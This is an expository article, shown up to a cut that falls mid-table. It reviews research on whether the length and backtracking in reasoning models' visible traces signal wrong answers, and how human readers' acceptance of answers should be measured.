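# Visible reasoning traces as warning signs of AI errors

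## What a reasoning trace is and how a warning sign is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it gives its answer. The reasoning trace is the full text of that working. It tends to look like a person's scratch paper, with attempts, checks and false starts left in. Some products let users read the trace, in full or in shortened form, and those users may hope to find signs in it that an answer is wrong. Long, hesitant working looks like such a sign. The questions are whether it is one and whether an ordinary reader can use it.

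Whether a feature of the trace predicts error and whether readers use it well are separate questions, mostly studied by different people. Machine-learning researchers check whether a feature, such as the trace's length, goes with error across many answers. Such a feature is a cue if a reader could use it to judge whether the answer is right. Researchers who study how people work with AI show people answers, with and without a trace, and record which ones they accept. Length could separate right answers from wrong ones quite well and still not help a reader who doesn't know how long a trace usually is. Readers can also react strongly to features unrelated to whether the answer is right.

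### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model writes its trace before its answer, so the trace is part of the input when the model produces the answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one such model. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, the company used a template that put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The model attempted each training question 16 times, and a program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and whether the tags were in place. Training then made the attempts that scored above the average for their question more likely, and the rest less likely. The score did not depend on what the model wrote between the reasoning tags.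 Even so, the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese within one trace, so DeepSeek trained R1 with an added reward for keeping to a single language, although its tests showed that this made the model slightly worse. R1's traces are therefore readable partly because DeepSeek trained the model to suit readers' preferences.

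Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, start from this kind of training and want people to stop describing such text as thinking. They argue that the training favours correct answers but does not guarantee that the trace is correct or that the answer follows from it. When a model writes "aha", the only difference at the next step is one more token in its input, so nobody should infer a sudden realisation. They worry that words like "thoughts" give users false confidence.

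The objection matters more to a user who reads a trace to learn why the model gave its answer, which requires a faithful record, than to one who wants a warning of errors. A warning only requires that the cue appear more often with wrong answers, whatever the cause. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) take roughly this approach in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They ask whether the displayed text helps people check the output, without assuming that it records the model's real computation.

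### Trace, summary and explanation

Suppose someone asks what happens to a price that a shop first cuts by 20% and then raises by 20%. An invented trace might run like this:

> The price goes down 20% and then up 20%, so maybe it ends up where it started. Wait, the second 20% applies to the lower price. If the price starts at 100, the cut gives 80, and 20% of 80 is 16, so the new price is 96. That is 4% below the start.

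The answer that follows, "4% lower", is right. "Maybe" is a hedge, a word or phrase that expresses doubt. "Wait" opens a backtrack, where the model drops one line of reasoning and starts another. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's traces, found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark such turns. But the word alone is weak evidence of a backtrack, since a model can write "wait" and then confirm what it already had. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs an AI judge to count a backtrack wherever the trace abandons or corrects an earlier idea, calculation or approach and adopts a new one, whatever the wording.

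Users often see a trace summary or an after-the-fact explanation instead of the trace itself. A trace summary is a shortened, reworded version of the trace. In this example, it might read, "Tried both changes on a price of 100 and found a 4% fall." An after-the-fact explanation is a justification that a model writes once the answer is fixed, such as, "The price ends 4% lower because 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96." Both are accurate, but neither includes the hedge or the backtrack from the trace.

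A summary is based on the trace, but an explanation may not be. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the effects of traces, summaries and explanations on human readers. R1 supplied the answers and the traces, and a second model summarised the traces. A third model wrote explanations arguing that each answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

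### Scoring a cue

The usual score for a cue is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the cue ranks a randomly chosen right answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Trace length is one possible warning sign. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that wrong answers tend to come with longer traces, so shorter traces are ranked as more reliable. Suppose a model answers seven questions. The four right answers have traces of 400, 700, 900 and 2,000 tokens, and the three wrong ones have traces of 700, 1,600 and 2,400. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the shorter trace, 0 if it has the longer one, and 0.5 if the traces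 are the same length.

| | Wrong: 700 | Wrong: 1,600 | Wrong: 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: 400 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right: 700 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Right: 900 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right: 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 8.5, so the AUROC is 8.5 / 12, or about 0.71. Many papers multiply by 100 and would report this as 71. Counting pairs this way gives the same number as measuring the area under the curve. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide for clinical laboratories, credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the area is equivalent to a standard statistic for comparing two sets of ranks.

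AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so doubling the length of every trace would leave the score at 0.71. It therefore suits a cue like length, which is not a probability. Calibration is a different measure, of how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) calls a confidence signal calibrated if answers with confidence *p* are right about *p* of the time. Devic and colleagues show that a model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling which answers are wrong. This happens if a model is right on 70% of questions and states 70% confidence on every one. Its AUROC is then 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

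AUROC can also mislead anyone who wants to know whether a particular answer is right. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. On the easy question, nine answers are right, and all ten get a certainty score of one. On the hard question, one answer is right, and all ten get a score of zero. The AUROC for the twenty answers pooled together is 0.9. Within either question it is 0.5, the same as chance, because all ten answers have the same score, so the score only distinguishes the easy question from the hard one.

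Learning that a question is hard for the model gives a user a reason to check the answer. But a high pooled score doesn't mean that the cue could pick the good answer out of several attempts at the same question. AUROC also doesn't provide a cut-off, because it compares an answer known to be right with one known to be wrong, and a user normally has one answer of unknown quality.

### Scoring a reader

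The basic measure of how people respond to a model's answers is the acceptance rate, the share of answers that a person judges correct or adopts. It needs to be calculated separately for right and wrong answers. Discrimination is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

Trust is different from all of these, because someone may distrust a system and still follow its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. They treat trust as an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people, and reliance as behaviour, which researchers can observe case by case.

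*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ten datasets in which people received AI advice on matters such as skin lesions and deepfake videos. When people had first reached a different conclusion from the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Their discrimination, the difference between these two rates, was about 14 percentage points. They were also generally reluctant to change their minds.

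Now take an invented reader. Without a trace she accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. With the trace in view she accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. She clearly finds the trace persuasive. Her discrimination was 20 points before and is 20 points now. Whether her judgements improve depends on how often the model is right, as a count over 100 answers shows:

| Model's accuracy | Trace shown? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reader's correct judgements |
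|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 |
| 50% | Yes | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60 |
| 90% | No | 54 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 60 |
| 90% | Yes | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 76 |

(A correct judgement is a right answer accepted or a wrong answer rejected.)

With a model that is right half the time, the ten extra right answers she accepts offset the ten extra wrong ones, and her accuracy stays at 60%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises from 60% to 76%. In general, if both acceptance rates rise by *t* and the model is right a share *p* of the time, the reader's accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1) × *t*. Accuracy therefore falls if the model is right less than half the time. With a model that is right 30% of the time, hers would drop from 60% to 52%.

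So a trace can raise a reader's trust, and the extra trust can even improve her results, without making her any better at spotting errors. In the 90% case, she accepts 18 more right answers but also two more wrong ones, six instead of four. She is worse off overall if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, which seems unlikely for a pub quiz but is easy to imagine for a drug dose.

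She could also have scored 90%, well above 76%, by accepting every answer from the 90% accurate model without reading at all. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) models the joint accuracy of a person and an AI as a function of how often the person follows the AI. As that share approaches 100%, joint accuracy converges on the AI's own. Raees and Papangelis would not call that appropriate reliance, since the person is merely complying and could not tell a bad answer from a good one.

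For a second reader, the trace does work as a warning. She still accepts 60% of right answers, but her acceptance of wrong ones falls from 40% to 20%, so the gap between the two rates doubles from 20 points to 40. With the model that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises only from 60% to 62%, while the first reader gained 16 points without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a trace helps people catch errors, and it gets worse as the model improves.

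Several groups have tried to separate the two effects. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect separately from the general readiness to accept advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) splits the loss in a decision into a part from relying on the AI too much or too little overall and a part from failing to tell the cases apart.

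The choice of measure can slightly affect the conclusion. On the signal-detection scale, the first reader's discrimination does rise, from about 0.51 to 0.59, because a move from 60% to 80% is a larger change on that scale than one from 40% to 60%. The difference in percentage points is easier to follow, but a small change on either measure deserves some caution.

The name of a measure can also be misleading. Palod and colleagues report "false trust", meaning the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For the first reader and the 50% model, false trust rises only from 40% to 43%, while the share of wrong answers she accepts rises from 40% to 60%.

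The experiment by Palod and colleagues also shows how to avoid mistaking general trust for good judgment. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The researchers point out that with a near-perfect model, people who trusted every answer would look like good judges whatever text accompanied it. When only half the answers are right, participants can improve their scores only by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

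## Wrong answers come with longer traces

In mathematics, science, chemistry and trivia, a reasoning model's wrong answers usually come with longer traces than its right ones. What a user can conclude from this depends on which traces the researchers compared. Some researchers pool a model's answers to many problems, while others compare its right and wrong answers across repeated attempts at the same problem.

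Pooling answers to different questions mixes the effect of difficulty into the comparison, so length can mislead just as the certainty scores did in the earlier example of an easy and a hard question. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on each of ten attempts at the easy question and gets nine right, then writes 10,000 on each of ten attempts at the hard one and gets one right. The right answers average 2,800 tokens and the wrong ones 9,200, even though right and wrong answers to the same question are equally long.

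Comparing attempts at the same problem holds difficulty constant, so if the wrong attempts still tend to be longer, the reason must lie in how those attempts went. This matters because a user can often tell that a question is hard, and trace length might add little to what she already knew if it only reflected difficulty.

### Comparing answers to different problems

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, gave three downloadable models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1) 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, ranging from olympiad mathematics to trivia. Depending on the benchmark, the median trace for a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace for a right one. The lengths overlapped heavily, though. As a predictor of errors, length alone reached an average AUROC of about 0.69, which is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable.

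Pooling several models also makes trace length harder to interpret. On the trivia questions, the lengths clustered around two values, which Braun and colleagues attribute to differences in how the models typically respond. A long trace may simply come from a model that tends to produce long ones.

In chemistry, *MolecularIQ* (2026) also reports that failed responses were consistently longer than successful ones across its ten best models, and suggests that models write more when they are struggling. But the failed responses come from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and the successful ones come from questions that the model got right every time. Because these are different questions, their difficulty could explain the whole difference in length.

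Two other papers support that explanation. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), wrong answers tended to have longer traces on all three datasets, and traces also grew as mathematics problems got harder. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. Errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of its three benchmarks and least clearly on the simplest. That analysis leaves out OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because the company does not disclose their actual reasoning. Most evidence on trace length likewise leaves out models whose reasoning is hidden.

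A model's stated confidence also falls as its traces get longer. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) asked models to give a confidence score from 0% to 100% with each answer. On about 1,700 science questions, accuracy and confidence were both lower when traces were longer, and confidence fell especially sharply in DeepSeek-R1. Calibration was roughly steady for traces under 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, it got somewhat worse in the smaller models, perhaps because their confidence fell less than their accuracy.

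Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models may detect internally that they are failing. That is possible, but their comparison is also between different problems. A model that gives low confidence whenever a question looks hard would produce the same result without detecting anything about its own attempt.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, compared the lengths of right and wrong attempts at the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain their results. They had two small reasoning models attempt 150 mathematics problems, 30 from each of five collections, ten times each. They dropped every problem that a model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, since those offer no comparison. On the remaining problems, the wrong attempts were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910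 for the larger. These are big gaps for models whose typical traces run to several thousand tokens.

The test is a side experiment in a paper about training models to write less. In the ShorterBetter method, a model attempts each training question several times, and the length of its shortest correct attempt becomes the target. An attempt earns reward for being correct and loses some for every token over or under the target. This training cut output length by 50% to 80% with little change in average accuracy. On AIME competition problems, the larger model's average output fell from 11,382 tokens to 5,288. A trace of 8,000 tokens would therefore be short for the original model and long for the retrained one, so a user can't judge whether a trace is unusually long without knowing which model wrote it.

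In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 attempts per problem from one ordinary chat model and one small reasoning model. Longer attempts were less accurate, both across the whole set of problems and within individual problems of varying difficulty.

The most detailed comparison comes from Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*. They had four larger open models answer each of 90 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions 20 times. For every question, they scored the attempt with the shortest trace, the one with the longest and one chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

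| Model | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | Science: shortest | Science: random | Science: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

The largest accuracy gap between the shortest and longest attempts is 34.5 points, for Nemotron on mathematics. Hassid and colleagues stress the advantage of short traces, but comparing the longest attempt with a random one is more useful for a warning sign. In all eight pairings of model and subject, choosing the longest attempt instead of a random one lowers accuracy more than choosing the shortest raises it. For QwQ on mathematics, choosing the shortest raises accuracy by 2.2 points, or two problems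 out of 90, while choosing the longest lowers it by 12.2. An unusually long trace is therefore a much stronger reason for doubt than an unusually short one is for confidence.

Hassid and colleagues turned this result into a question-answering method called short-m@k. The model starts *k* attempts at the same question in parallel. As soon as *m* attempts finish their traces, the system stops the rest and takes a majority vote among those that finished, with ties going to the shortest trace. With *m* = 1, the system uses the answer from the first attempt to finish.

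With only a few attempts, picking the single shortest one did about as well as or better than the usual approach, which lets every attempt finish and takes a majority vote. It also used up to 40% fewer tokens. With more attempts, ordinary voting overtook it on three of the four models. Voting among the three shortest attempts beat ordinary voting for nearly every model and number of attempts, and was up to 33% faster. The method uses only the length of a trace, not its content, so length alone carries information about which answers are right. A user usually has only one attempt to go on, but she could ask the same question several times and prefer the answer with the shortest trace, if the product shows her how long each trace was.

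Training on short traces helped much less. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 example traces, choosing the shortest, the longest or a random trace for each question. The larger model averaged 57.9% in mathematics after training on the shortest traces and 56.3% after training on random ones. The smaller model gained nothing in mathematics.

### Where difficulty hides the gap

Hassid and colleagues also sorted the questions into thirds by how often each model got them right, which shows how difficulty and correctness combine. These are the average trace lengths for R1-Distill 32B in mathematics:

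| Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 4,900 tokens | 13,700 tokens |
| Middle third | 10,900 tokens | 17,300 tokens |
| Hardest third | 14,400 tokens | 15,800 tokens |

Wrong answers have longer traces in every row, but a right answer to a hard question takes slightly more tokens, on average, than a wrong answer to an easy one. A trace of 14,000 tokens is good reason to worry if the question is easy for the model, but almost no reason if it is hard. A reader has to know what length is normal for questions of that kind, and most users have no way to find out.

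For this model the gap also shrinks as the questions get harder, from 8,800 tokens to 1,400. On the hardest third of the science questions, where these models failed most often, trace length did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. Three of the four models wrote slightly longer traces for their right answers, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 17,900 tokens for both. Those questions are multiple choice, so some of the right answers may be lucky guesses after failed reasoning, which would blur any difference.

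### Backtracks in right and wrong attempts

Long traces might contain more steps towards the answer or more changes of direction. To find out, Hassid and colleagues counted words and phrases that often mark a backtrack, including "wait", "alternatively", "hmm" and "not sure". In mathematics, the wrong attempts contained many more of them:

| Model | Average count, right attempts | Average count, wrong attempts |
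|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 106 | 269 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 95 | 352 |
| QwQ 32B | 182 | 269 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 188 | 323 |

The science questions showed the same pattern, though the gaps were mostly smaller. The counts overstate backtracking because the word list includes "but" and "however", which often appear in ordinary reasoning. The table also pools different problems, so the wrong attempts come disproportionately from hard ones.

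R1-Distill 32B also spaced its markers further apart in right attempts, averaging 117 tokens per marker, compared with 63 in wrong ones. Hassid and colleagues take this to mean that a model explores fewer paths in more depth when it is right, and drops each path sooner when it is wrong. DeepSeek-R1 did not fit this pattern in mathematics, averaging 92 tokens per marker in right attempts and 102 in wrong ones.

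Longer traces have room for more markers, so the researchers also compared traces of similar length. For traces of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, R1-Distill 32B averaged 171 markers in right attempts and 279 in wrong ones. Most other comparisons showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 was again the exception in mathematics, where its right attempts contained more markers than its wrong ones in six of seven length bands. It was also the most accurate of the four models, so a high count of backtracks may not be a warning sign in stronger models.

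### Why wrong attempts run long

Researchers have found evidence for several causes, and more than one can be at work in the same trace.

The simplest explanation is difficulty. Harder problems take more steps to solve, and every extra step is another chance to go wrong, so length and error rise together even if neither causes the other. Difficulty probably accounts for much of the length gap between wrong and right answers when different problems are pooled, but it cannot explain a gap between attempts at the same problem.

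An early mistake can explain why wrong answers come with longer traces. The model picks an unsuitable method or misreads the question, its later steps don't fit together, and it writes more and more text trying to fix them. Wang and colleagues read attempts of different lengths at the same problem and found that the long ones typically began with a serious mistake.

They tested the idea by cutting wrong attempts off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length, having the model continue from each point, and comparing its accuracy with a fresh start on the same problem. For most wrong attempts, keeping just the first 20% lowered accuracy significantly, and keeping more lowered it further. Some drop is expected because every opening came from a failed attempt. But much of the harm occurs before the trace becomes long, so the length is largely a symptom of the failure.

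Yi and colleagues reproduce an example trace. The problem, about two dog walkers, asks for a nonzero number *x*. The model keeps deriving *x* = 0, reinterprets "pay ratio", and gets zero again. Many lines begin with "Wait".

In that trace, the model also failed to stop. A trace ends only when the model generates a closing marker, and a model that has found no satisfactory answer may keep revising. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied this in 6,000 traces that one model, Qwen3-8B, wrote for 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, rated how strongly each line reversed earlier work.

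Right traces usually had their first backtrack earlier than wrong ones, not counting the mildest reversals. On the 2024 problems, it came after about 2,000 words in right traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. But wrong traces backtracked more often near the end. In the last twentieth of a trace, a line had a 21–25% chance of being a backtrack if the answer was wrong, compared with 4–5% if it was right. Wrong traces also had more clusters of backtracks, typically between four and five, compared with about two in right traces.

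This analysis measures position as a share of each trace, so the greater length of wrong traces does not explain the result. An early "wait" is therefore poor evidence of an error, much weaker than repeated reversals near the end. But the comparison pools problems of varying difficulty, so some of the late backtracking may reflect harder questions.

Models sometimes fail to stop even when their answer is right. In another trace from Yi and colleagues, the model solves an equation, checks that *x* = 5 works, and then starts over with a second method that gives the same answer. Habits like this lengthen correct traces too, which makes length a less reliable sign of error.

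The last cause is partly an artefact of testing. Researchers cap the number of tokens, and a trace that reaches the cap stops there, often without an answer. If they count it as wrong, they add one of the longest possible traces to the wrong group. Yi and colleagues show one trace, capped at 16,000 tokens, that breaks down into strings of "Wait" and stray punctuation. Their description of the 150-problem test does not mention removing unfinished attempts, so the cap may explain some of the gap of more than 5,000 tokens.

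Unfinished traces cannot explain the whole pattern. Hassid and colleagues left them out, which they say often result from endless loops, and Braun and colleagues left out truncated responses. Both still found longer traces for wrong answers. Leaving these traces out also makes the result more relevant to users, who can already see when an answer is missing.

None of these causes requires length itself to make answers worse. Braun and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although their aim was to test automatic measures of uncertainty. They asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, and recorded the answers it gave without reasoning. They then filled the space for reasoning with counting (1, 2, 3 and so on), up to 20,000 tokens of it, and placed the same answer after it. At every length, they checked that the model would still give this answer.

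The padding changed several of the uncertainty measures. Those that sum uncertainty over every token rose steadily, and those that average it drifted towards the low value typical of counting. A reader who judged only by length, or by the summed measures, would grow more suspicious of an answer that had not changed. The experiment shows that a trace can become far longer without the answer becoming less reliable, but it covers only very easy questions and one model. It also padded the traces with counting, which is very different from a mistaken argument that could well lead a model to abandon a right answer.

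### A task where longer traces did slightly better

Most of these results come from questions with a single correct answer. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) uses a more open-ended task, in which models were asked to map the causes and effects described in each of 292 academic papers. A second model graded every map with an F1 score, which combines how much of the map is valid with how much of the original it captures.

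Longer traces were associated with slightly better scores in five of the six models analysed. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model. The correlations in the other five ranged from 0.05 to 0.17, and only those for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 were statistically significant. Even at a correlation of 0.17, length accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores. The average score rose most clearly for Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 in the longest, but scores varied widely within each quarter.

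The nature of the task may explain the reversal. The models' maps were mostly valid but left out a great deal, so extra working could help by finding more causes and effects. In a competition problem, extra working often means that the first method failed. Text length may also have contributed, since longer papers tended to mention more of the causes and effects explicitly, which made the task easier, and may have prompted longer traces. The comparison is across problems, so it cannot separate these explanations.

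Some of QwQ's longest traces consisted of small, repeated formatting changes rather than reasoning. On a task like this, longer traces are slightly more likely to accompany correct answers than wrong ones, but the relationship is so weak that users would do best to ignore length.

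## How well length predicts a single error

Wrong answers can have longer traces on average even if length is a weak predictor of whether any one answer is wrong. *Mat-Pref* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about inorganic materials. The model was right 61% of the time when its trace was 1,000 to 2,000 characters long, 55% of the time when it was longer, and about 60% of the time overall. A user who saw a trace of more than 2,000 characters should therefore have lowered her estimate of the chance that the answer was right by about five points, but the answer was still more likely to be right than wrong.

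In that model, traces averaged 1,764 characters for wrong answers and 1,712 for right ones. Many reasoning models show a much bigger gap, so length should predict their errors better. AUROC measures how well length predicts errors, as the chance that a right answer has a shorter trace than a wrong one.

### Before and after reasoning training

Devic and colleagues tested length on six reasoning models. All six grew out of the Qwen2.5 family, so the researchers could compare them with two Qwen2.5 chat models that had no reasoning training. The models answered ten sets of 1,000 questions, most of them multiple choice, on subjects such as medicine, science and trivia. The researchers ran every set with three different prompts, each of which also asked the model how confident it was. These are the AUROCs averaged over all sets and prompts:

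| Model | Length | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (no reasoning training) | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT 32B | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 32B | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (no reasoning training) | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron 7B | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
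| OpenThinker3 7B | 0.622 | 0.607 | 0.649 |

Length has an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.75 for the reasoning models, and between 0.57 and 0.60 for the chat models. For a reasoning model, length predicts errors about as well as the model's own confidence rating, and it can be measured without asking for one. When the researchers stopped asking for a confidence rating, the AUROC of length hardly changed.

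Individual results vary a lot around these averages. Trace length scored 0.85 for OpenThinker2 on one set of trivia questions, but 0.49 for Nemotron on a set of graduate-level questions, which is no better than chance.

Length and stated confidence together predicted errors better than either did alone. The researchers rescaled the two to have the same average and spread, then added them. For the four larger reasoning models, the sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 comparisons. The rescaling uses the lengths of all the answers in a set, though, so someone with a single trace can't do it.

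### Difficulty and the training method

Length might predict errors only because hard questions take longer. To check, Devic and colleagues gave OpenThinker2 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty. Length still predicted errors better than chance within each difficulty level. This is weaker evidence than comparing repeated attempts at the same problem, because GPT-4o's difficulty levels may not match how hard the problems are for OpenThinker2. The researchers make a similar point. They also found that length and stated confidence both tend to be less reliable cues where the model is often wrong, which is where a user most needs a warning.

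A second worry is that training may make models write more when they are wrong. Many reasoning models learn through GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. The original version divides each attempt's reward or penalty by its length. A wrong attempt of 8,000 tokens therefore gets half the penalty per token that a 4,000-token one gets, so training discourages it less. Right attempts get more reward per token when they are shorter, so training favours brevity in those.

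A corrected version called Dr. GRPO removes this division. Devic and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5 chat model for about 200 steps with each version. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with ordinary GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the bias cannot be the whole explanation. But a gain of three points is small compared with the gaps in the table above. More than two thirds of the gain came from the two sets of trivia questions, and on one of those, length's AUROC only improved from worse than chance to roughly chance.

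Skywork-OR1's developers also removed the division, and length predicts its errors well. But they built the model on R1-Distill, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Skywork-OR1 could have inherited the habit from those traces, so it isn't clearly better evidence.

### Forks in the trace

Devic and colleagues attribute much of the effect to "forking" tokens, which tend to appear where the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. After "20% of 80 is", nearly all the probability goes to "16". At the start of a new sentence, "So", "Wait" and "Maybe" might all be plausible, and the trace could go in very different directions depending on which one the model picks.

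For each set of questions, the researchers found the 50 tokens with the highest average uncertainty and counted how often they appeared in each trace. With OpenThinker2, this count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length in the same test. On this account, a long trace is a warning sign because it contains many points where the model could easily have continued differently.

The evidence also fits the opposite account, that the count works because longer traces contain more of every common word. In the reasoning models, the median correlation between the count and trace length was well above 0.8. Adding the two gave 0.739, practically the same as the count alone, so they mostly carry the same information. The experiments don't show which of them matters.

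### Open answers and multiple choice

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that reasoning training is what makes length useful. (His summary of the earlier results gives a range of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for the others. The 0.79 appears to come from length combined with stated confidence, since no average for length alone is that high.)

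Qwen3 has a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, so he could test the same model with and without reasoning, which is an advantage over comparing different models. He did this at two sizes, and also tested two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately makes eight models. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers.

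On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the AUROC of output length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929, with the larger Gemma-3 model scoring highest. The average was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. This null result is more convincing because Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be a stronger cue in the reasoning models.

Question format made a much bigger difference. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on three sets of open-ended mathematics problems, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on two multiple-choice sets.

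Althoubi suggests that the two papers' results differ because they used different kinds of questions. Most of the questions that Devic and colleagues used test knowledge, often with a choice of answers. He argues that response length varies little on such questions, so it can't separate right from wrong answers. In open-ended mathematics, length varies widely and increases with difficulty.

Guessing is another reason to expect lower AUROCs on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40. It will get about 10 of the guesses right, giving 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Nothing in the model's output can distinguish the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Even a cue that ranked every known answer above every wrong one would rank a lucky guess above an unlucky one only half the time, so its AUROC could be at most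 60/70 + ½ × 10/70, or about 0.93.

Althoubi derives the general formula and applies it to a different cue, agreement among repeated answers, but the same reasoning applies to length. The ceiling can be low for a weak model. The smaller Gemma-3 model got 39% on a four-option science test, which implies that more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses and that no cue could score above 0.735.

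Question format explains much of the variation in how well length predicts errors, but not all of it. For the four larger reasoning models that Devic and colleagues tested, length scored between 0.73 and 0.82 on medical exam questions but only 0.55 to 0.64 on graduate-level ones, although both sets are multiple choice. The type of model can't explain this difference, because the same models answered both sets. Guessing may explain some of it, since the models got about 84% of the medical questions right but only about 44% of the graduate-level ones.

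Among the 32B models in the table above, length scored 0.60 without reasoning training and between 0.67 and 0.75 with it, on identical questions, so the mathematics results don't show that this training makes no difference elsewhere. Most plausibly, length can be a strong cue without the training when the task itself produces both short and long answers, and the training helps on questions that a chat model would answer at about the same length whether it was right or wrong.

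The highest scores should also be discounted somewhat. MATH-500 mixes easy problems with hard ones, so length there partly reflects difficulty. Unanswered questions may also raise the scores, mostly on AIME, one of the other mathematics sets. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model gave no answer in about 8% of its AIME attempts, and these made up more than a quarter of the attempts marked wrong. Such attempts are long, so counting them as errors would raise the AUROC.

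### On other benchmarks

Althoubi also compared length's AUROC on MATH-500 with its AUROC on his other four benchmarks pooled. The pooled AUROC was lower for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. Length's AUROC dropped more than that of any of the three other cues in six models, and was almost tied for the largest drop in the other two.

He concludes that length transfers badly to new material. That may be too simple. Length does not have to be fitted to anything, and his highest score, 0.965, came from AMC, one of the four "unfamiliar" benchmarks. The pool also contains both multiple-choice sets, so part of the drop is the effect of format again. Pooling probably does some of the damage as well, because each benchmark has its own usual length. These are the figures for the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on:

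| Benchmark | Format | Average output (tokens) | Accuracy |
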